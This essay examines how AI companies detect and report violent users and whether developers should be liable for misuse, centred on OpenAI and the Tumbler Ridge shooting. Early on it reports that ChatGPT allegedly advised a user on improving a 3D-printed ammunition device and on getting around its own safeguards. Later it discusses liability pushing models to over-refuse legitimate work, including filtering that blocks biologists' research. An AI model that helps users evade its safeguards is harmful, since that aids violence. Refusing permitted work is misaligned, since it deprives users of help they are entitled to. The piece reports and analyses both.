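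The two versions could both be true. O'Leary's letter gives the company's conclusion but not whether any reviewers disagreed. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees looked at the posts, and they could easily have disagreed about something this uncertain.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT helped her. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its own safeguards. A judge has allowed the parties to black out conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The refusal safeguards may therefore have failed as well, though nobody has established that the advice played any part in the shooting.

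### Where the process broke down

Logs help prevent misuse only if someone searches them for the right thing. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company had the distressing conversations on its servers but didn't realize how many there were. In Van Rootselaar's case, however, the software flagged her account and people read what she had written.

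The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means days or weeks, the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly in June. But such a rule will miss anyone who is still months away from an attack. A company could watch the account for signs that the user is getting closer to an attack, but OpenAI had closed the account.

A banned user can easily return if the company doesn't check who opens the next account, and some of the hackers and propagandists whom AI companies ban do so. Van Rootselaar's ban may have made her harder to detect, because reviewers knew the history of her first account but had no reason to connect the second one to it. Identity checks would make returning harder, but OpenAI would also have to check hundreds of millions of harmless people, and a banned user could still use another company's chatbot or download a model.

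The threat of punishment could not make up for these failures. It does little to deter someone who intends to die in the attack, as with some potential bioweapon attackers. Someone has to use the log to intervene before such an attack to prevent it. A referral to the police can then act as a restriction, because they might take away a gun or bring the person to a doctor.

British Columbia argues that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but the police would have had to take the call seriously, find grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later. If each of those steps had an even chance of success, the call would have had a one in eight chance of preventing the shooting. With eight victims, it would have saved one life in expectation, which is an enormous benefit from one phone call. But OpenAI would have had to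 call about every account that looked equally worrying, and most of those people would never have hurt anyone.

### A looser threshold

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said publicly that human reviewers could report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. O'Leary wrote in the February letter that the company had relaxed its criteria for referral. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it were discovered today, and promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

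OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the procedure. Software flags a conversation and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or, in a small number of cases, pass it on for a deeper investigation. The company tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has kept the words "imminent" and "credible" in its threshold but changed how much evidence it requires to apply them.

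After a shooting, it is easier to say that one would now report the shooter than to know how many other accounts the new criteria catch. OpenAI has not said how many people it would have reported in June 2025 under a rule loose enough to include Van Rootselaar.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI also announced new restrictions. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures don't require anyone to decide whether a particular user is dangerous enough to report.

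### Why almost every alarm is false

Very few people commit mass murder, so even an excellent detector will mostly flag people who won't. Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot and 1 in 10 million of them is planning a serious attack, which makes 120 dangerous users. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of those 120 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. These rates are invented, and the detector is probably better than any real one.

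True alarms = 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119

False alarms = 1.2 billion × 0.001 ≈ 1.2 million

Share of alarms that are true = 119 ÷ (119 + 1.2 million) ≈ 0.01%

So only about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous, and the company can't send every alarm to the police. Human reviewers have to remove the false alarms first. The table assumes they also dismiss a tenth of the real threats by mistake.

| Group | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
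|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the software | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Left if reviewers clear 99% of false alarms | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Left if reviewers clear 99.99% of false alarms | 107 | 120 | Nearly half |

Reviewers who are right about 99% of the harmless users would still refer 12,000 of them to the police. For about half of the referrals to be correct, reviewers could wrongly refer only one harmless user in 10,000. These are also the hardest cases, because the software has already let through the conversations that look innocent. Reviewers usually have only the text to judge by, and a novelist, a frightened teenager and a future killer may type much the same thing.

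Review time is less of an obstacle than accuracy. Reviewing 1.2 million alarms at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working full-time for a year. A large company can afford that staff if the alarms are a year's worth, but not all large companies seem to have tried to review on that scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of messages it had to review.

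The answer depends heavily on how common the danger is. If 1 user in 100,000 is planning some kind of violence, there are 12,000 dangerous users instead of 120. The same software and reviewers, who clear 99% of false alarms, would then produce about 10,700 correct referrals and 12,000 wrong ones. Referral should therefore work much better against stalking or threats to a former partner, which are fairly common, than against school shootings. In both cases it will miss people who never tell a chatbot what they are planning.

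### How often companies call the police

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say which countries received them, how many led to an arrest, how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

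OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat, but OpenAI could calculate it only if police shared their findings.

Anthropic's statement about sharing information with governments "where appropriate" is too general to compare with OpenAI's threshold for violence. A count from one company also can't show what is normal for the industry.

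Reports of child abuse material give some idea of what happens when the law requires reporting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Per quarter, that is about 300 times the number of referrals for violence. The legal duty explains only part of the difference. Software can recognise a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint, and possessing the image is already a crime, whereas a violent sentence may not signal a real threat.

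Police and other government agencies can also ask OpenAI for user data. In the second half of 2025, they made 75 requests for the content of users' conversations, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. In the next six months, content requests rose to 146 and emergency requests to 28, which suggests that investigators are learning that chat logs are worth requesting.

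### Chat logs as evidence

One referral ended in a conviction. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described her hobbies and the places she went, and said he had bought guns. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local police who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation with two years of electronic monitoring, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

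He had named a victim, a method and a date, so OpenAI would presumably have reported him under the old rule as well. Even in a case this clear, nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, and his lawyer later said he did not own any guns.

In a more troubling case in Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the man for 54 days. They released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

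If that is true, it is a serious gap. The chatbot's replies could show that the conversation was a story or a role-play, or that the chatbot had encouraged the user. They could also make the user look worse. A court that sees only the user's messages can't tell which, so a company that refers someone should hand over the whole exchange.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, nobody is left to convict, and the families are using the logs as evidence against the company that kept them. This gives other companies a reason to keep shorter records, which would help their users' privacy but make investigations harder.

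### The cost to everyone else

In the invented example, strangers would read the private conversations of 1.2 million harmless people to find 119 dangerous ones. Some people tell a chatbot about illnesses, affairs or thoughts they have never mentioned to anyone. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and must keep what they read confidential. But Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that other people were reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contained sensitive personal information.

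A mistaken referral to the police can do more damage than a mistaken reading. OpenAI has warned that the police may turn up at the home of someone who has broken no law. Van Dort adds that a visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. This risk is probably greatest for people in a mental-health crisis, who are also the most likely to write something alarming.

People who are afraid of their own violent thoughts may also tell nobody if they expect a call to the police. They might otherwise confide in a chatbot first, and a good answer could lead them to a doctor. Opponents of a legal duty on therapists to warn potential victims have long made the same argument about patients. Chatbot users who do intend harm can also switch to a downloaded model. Publicizing referrals widely could therefore deter some casual threats but make the most dangerous users harder to detect.

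These drawbacks are a reason to keep the threshold for referrals high, but not to abandon referrals. If a trained reviewer believes that a named person is in danger, that person's life clearly matters more than the user's privacy. Cases like Van Rootselaar's are harder because reviewers may see a disturbing interest in violence but no clear plan.

### Should the law require a report?

Van Dort, writing for a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that OpenAI did not break Canadian law by not contacting police, and would not have broken American law either. Both countries let a company disclose a user's data in an emergency, but neither requires it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops communication providers from giving customers' messages to the government, with an exception if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death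 or serious injury.

Van Dort would make reporting compulsory, using the American rules on child abuse material as a model. Under those rules, a provider that knows of such material must report it to a national tipline as soon as reasonably possible. The tipline passes the report to the right police force, and the biggest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. For threats of violence, experts working with a new tipline would decide which reports should go to the police. The EU already requires large online platforms to promptly inform the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

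The proposal would take the decision away from a company that has commercial reasons to stay quiet. It would also let one group of experts see threats made on several providers' chatbots, so they might still know about a user's earlier threats after the user switched chatbots. That could have helped with Van Rootselaar's second account, but only if somebody had linked it to her.

But Van Dort suggests that companies report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat, which would give the tipline the same base-rate problem the companies have. In the invented example, it would have to sort through 1.2 million reports to find 119 dangerous people. If companies instead reported only what their own staff judged serious, the tipline would have a manageable number of cases, but the companies would still make the decision that mattered most in June 2025.

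The penalties could also lead companies to report too much, because they would be fined for failing to report but not for over-reporting. The child-protection law applies only to what a provider actually knows and does not require it to search. If a law on violent threats worked the same way, a company could reduce its legal risk by not looking for them. Van Dort accepts that a mandatory rule might not have resolved the Tumbler Ridge case, because the threat was not clearly imminent.

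A modest reporting requirement still seems worthwhile. It could make companies report clear threats against identifiable people, and publish how many reports they made and how many proved justified. Companies would use their own judgement in borderline cases, but outsiders would have some way to check it.

### The lawsuits so far

Families and survivors sued OpenAI in California, where the company is based. In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced another 30 suits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit later that month. If it wins, the money will go to the town, partly for a new school.

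OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental-health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account had worked in California.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument seems better suited to claims about what ChatGPT said than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

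Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his claim of a duty to warn on a California case holding that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is weak for the vast majority of chats, which nobody at OpenAI reads, but stronger for an account that trained staff have read and discussed, particularly if two of them did recommend calling the police.

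OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, partly because much of the material was already public and neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not, the Act does not limit when the company may report a user.

The judge ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, while the parties work out how to handle the conversations about weapons and explosives. She did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. The logs may show how alarming the messages looked, but anyone reading them now will know about the shooting, unlike the reviewers in June 2025.

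## Making AI developers pay for misuse

The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting want a court to make it pay for a crime that one of its users committed. Economists have long studied when this kind of liability prevents more harm than telling companies in advance which precautions to take. They developed the theory for accidents such as oil spills and car crashes, but most of it also applies when a company's product helps somebody commit a crime.

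### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability has an advantage if the company understands the risk better than a regulator, because the company can then choose its own precautions. It works badly if the company could not pay for the harm, or if victims might never sue. Liability also has an advantage in administrative costs, because courts spend money only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful companies too.

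The table applies these considerations to two kinds of AI misuse.

| Question | Fraud with many small losses | Attack that kills thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk better? | The developer, which can see how people use its hosted model | Unclear: the developer knows the model, but governments know more about possible attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue? | Rarely, because they don't know which model wrote the message and have lost too little to hire a lawyer | Yes, if investigators could link the attack to a model |
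| What would the system cost to run? | A lot for each pound recovered | Little until an attack happens |

Liability is weak in both cases, but for different reasons. A developer could afford to compensate fraud victims but would rarely have to. In theory, courts could correct this by multiplying the damages. If one victim in 50 sued, the developer would have to pay that victim 50 times the loss to face the full cost of the fraud. Courts don't normally do this, though a state can get a similar result by suing on behalf of all its residents.

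Liability should work best for misuse that is serious enough to sue over, small enough for the developer to pay for, and easy to trace. The sexualised images that Grok made nearly meet all three conditions. xAI could see the requests and could afford to compensate many victims, and Grok posted the images from its own account, so their source was clear.

### The limit set by a firm's assets

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a company chooses the precautions that minimise this total:

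cost of precautions + chance of harm × chance of a suit × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

The last term causes the problem with mass-casualty attacks. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and victims would certainly sue.

Expected harm = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

Most the firm can expect to lose = $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

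The firm's financial incentive to prevent the harm is a hundredth of what it should be. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $5 million, so the firm has no financial reason to adopt it. The incentive would be no stronger if the possible harm were $10 trillion, because the firm can't lose more than it has.

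The shortfall is smaller for larger companies because they have more to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and a firm of that size would expect to lose $500 million in the example, half of the expected harm. Victims would collect much less, because the share price would collapse after such an attack. But the owners would still lose their money, which is enough to give them an incentive to prevent one.

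Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is usually best when liability alone gives companies only somewhat too little incentive to take care. A regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If that incentive is weak enough, however, no company does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. This is probably the case for a small developer whose model could help someone start an epidemic. Shavell's analysis leaves out motives other than money, though, and most executives would presumably rather not contribute to thousands of deaths even if doing so cost them nothing.

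### Three legal routes and one obstacle

An injured person could sue a developer for *negligence*, but would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. This is difficult because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for an AI model, and because the developer holds most of the evidence.

*Product liability* concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The victim has to show that the product was defective, for instance because the company could have chosen a safer design or did not warn users of a danger.

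*Strict liability* for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil thinks courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

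When someone misuses an AI system, that person's crime comes between the developer and the harm. American courts often hold that a defendant is not liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries may have to compensate the next victim.

OpenAI is relying on this obstacle in lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged him or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI answers that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also says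 it could not have known what he was planning. That argument is harder to make when the company's staff have already read the user's messages, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Strict liability might get past the obstacle. In 1978 Alaska's supreme court held the operator of an explosives storage site liable for an explosion that thieves had set off to hide an earlier theft. The court reasoned that theft and misuse are among the dangers of storing explosives. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that can help build weapons, but would first have to accept that developing such a model resembles storing explosives. Legislators can also limit liability for misuse. Since 2005, American law has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

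### Paying for near misses

Weil is probably the best-known advocate of developer liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate the most advanced models properly.

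Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters. In Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to guard against even greater harm.

His solution is punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Courts would award them after smaller incidents if the developer's conduct had also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

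In the earlier example, the firm's expected loss is $990 million too small. Suppose the same carelessness also has a one-in-five chance of causing a minor incident that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages would have to be $990 million × 5, or about $5 billion, which the firm could just about pay. If the chance were one in 20, the award would have to be almost $20 billion, twice what the firm is worth. Punitive damages therefore make up the shortfall only if small incidents are fairly common compared with catastrophes. That may not be true of biological weapons, where failed attempts could easily go unnoticed.

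American constitutional law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the minor incident did $10 million of harm, that would limit the award to about $90 million, less than a tenth of the shortfall even if the incident were certain to happen. Unless the Court makes an exception, Weil's proposal can provide only a small part of the full incentive in such a case.

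A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could block clumsy requests from amateurs, who cause most of the minor incidents, and do little about trained scientists. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He says courts should base punitive damages largely on how closely the risk of the small harm is tied to the risk of the catastrophe. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate something that experts can't. Anthropic's estimates of one biological risk differ by a factor of 400.

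### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance gives a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, since a good insurer charges careless customers more. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The amount of cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

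*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, expects insurers to tie premiums to particular safety practices, as cyber insurers have begun to do. It also notes that cyber insurers still struggle to tell which security measures reduce risk most, despite asking customers increasingly detailed questions. AI insurers would have far fewer past losses to learn from.

Misuse is especially hard to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is otherwise optimistic about insuring AI, says insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse and that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. One reason is that criminals react to insurance. For instance, a ransomware gang can demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay.

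The paper estimates that private insurers could manage catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. If the firm in the example had to buy $30 billion of cover, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would be $30 million. That is three times the firm's expected loss without insurance, but only 3% of the expected harm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrower rule for some catastrophic accidents, under which liability would be strict, limited and exclusive. The developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, but only up to a fixed sum, and victims could not sue anyone else. American law treats nuclear power stations broadly similarly. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it also lets the developer ignore any harm above that limit.

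A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid the limit set by the firm's assets, because the firm would pay $1 billion whether or not the attack happened. But the government would have to estimate the risk beforehand, whereas a court only has to measure harm that has already occurred.

### Innovation, open weights and over-refusal

Courts make mistakes, so a developer may lose a case even if it took every reasonable precaution. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show how this uncertainty can discourage companies from entering a market or developing something new. They propose that a regulator set safety standards in advance, and that companies that comply face lower penalties or, in some situations, no lawsuits at all. This would help a small company that can't afford years of litigation. But a developer would have less reason to address a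 danger it knew the standard had missed, and AI standards can become outdated within months.

Liability could also make models refuse too much. Suppose answering a type of security question earns the developer 10 cents, is worth $5 to the average user and causes $1 of expected harm through occasional misuse. Society gains $4 from each answer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 90 cents on each, so it would refuse unless it could charge users more. Cautious filtering already prevents some biologists from using Fable 5 for their research, and a company facing lawsuits would probably filter more. Verified access reduces this problem because it lowers the expected harm from the users who pass the check.

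Liability would be hardest for open-weight developers, because they can't monitor a model for misuse or withdraw it after publishing it. They might have to pay for crimes committed years later. Some advocates of strict liability think developers should bear this risk when they release weights. Others will see it as an effective ban on open release, which would hurt hospitals that rely on downloaded models as well as criminals.

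Liability might not stop the criminals either. An American victim would have great trouble collecting damages from a Chinese developer, so liability could discourage American developers from publishing weights while people kept downloading Chinese ones. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine similarly announced that they would cut back on American shipments in tankers they owned or managed. Part of the trade could then pass to shipowners with fewer assets for victims to claim.

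### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because EU governments and the European Parliament showed no sign of agreeing on it.

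The EU has a revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, which would settle one of OpenAI's arguments in Florida. A company is still liable for damage caused by a defect even if another person's act contributed to it. The victim must prove that the model was defective, though courts can ease the burden in technically complex cases. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it won't help most victims of fraud. It also doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

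Two US Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their systems if they published certain information about those systems.

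States have also considered going further. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they didn't. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, now wants a law aimed directly at misuse. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

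Several states have instead passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they manage risks.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
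| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws fine developers for failing to publish or report, not for the harm that misuse causes. Developers owe these duties to the state, so someone injured by a misused model gets no compensation under the laws. The fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, a thousandth of the expected harm in the example.

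The disclosure laws could still make lawsuits more effective. A published framework gives plaintiffs a written promise to compare with what the company did, and an incident report may reveal whose model an attacker used. But a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write a vague framework and interpret "incident" narrowly, so liability may also reduce what the public learns.

### The attorneys general against OpenAI

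On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit accuses the company and Sam Altman of ignoring safety warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Its ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida prosecutors are separately running a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State University gunman.

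Eight more states sued on 14 October. Republican attorneys general brought seven of the suits, for Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and the eighth state was Arizona (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Of these, only planning attacks is deliberate misuse. The suits also accuse OpenAI of creating "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

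The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, as Levy (2026) explains in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. This avoids the problem that someone else committed the crime, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving its customers only has to prove that the company misled people about the product, not that the chatbot caused a particular shooting. But OpenAI could partly answer such a claim by changing its advertising without changing the model.

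Florida has also asked for more than honest advertising, Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. On 28 September it requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. If the court granted it, a lawsuit about past harm would restrict future models, with a judge acting as the regulator. Shavell's first consideration counts against this, since a judge in Florida will know less about the risks of an unbuilt model than its developer or a specialist agency.

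### Do lawsuits change safeguards?

Even without an injunction, developer liability combines the two strategies. It holds the company accountable after the event, and the company responds by restricting its users beforehand. In the simple model of the offender's choice, a lawsuit against OpenAI raises the effort the offender needs (C), because OpenAI tightens its filters, but leaves the offender's own chance of punishment (p) and its size (S) unchanged. It can therefore affect someone who doesn't fear prison, which the threat of prosecution can't. As with other restrictions, though, the offender can switch to a model whose developer nobody can sue.

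The clearest recent example of a lawsuit changing a product comes from social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The new measures were part of the agreement, so the lawsuits almost certainly caused them. Levy adds that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that must adopt a costly safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost, so a lawsuit can spread a safeguard well beyond the company that lost or settled.

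For AI, the evidence is mostly that new restrictions followed lawsuits. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued over harm to their children, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit. It added limits on information about weapons and past attacks on 30 October, 16 days after the eight states sued.

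Lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but companies also face pressure from parents, journalists and legislators, often over the same events. OpenAI may have started work on ChatGPT for Teens before Florida sued. Most of the changes protect young users from the chatbot, and only the October limits are clearly aimed at people who want to hurt others. None of the companies has published figures showing whether misuse fell afterwards.

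The best-measured case of liability changing companies' precautions is still the rule that made British banks refund victims of transfer scams. Banks knew in advance exactly what they would owe under that rule, but no AI developer yet knows what it would owe for misuse of its models.
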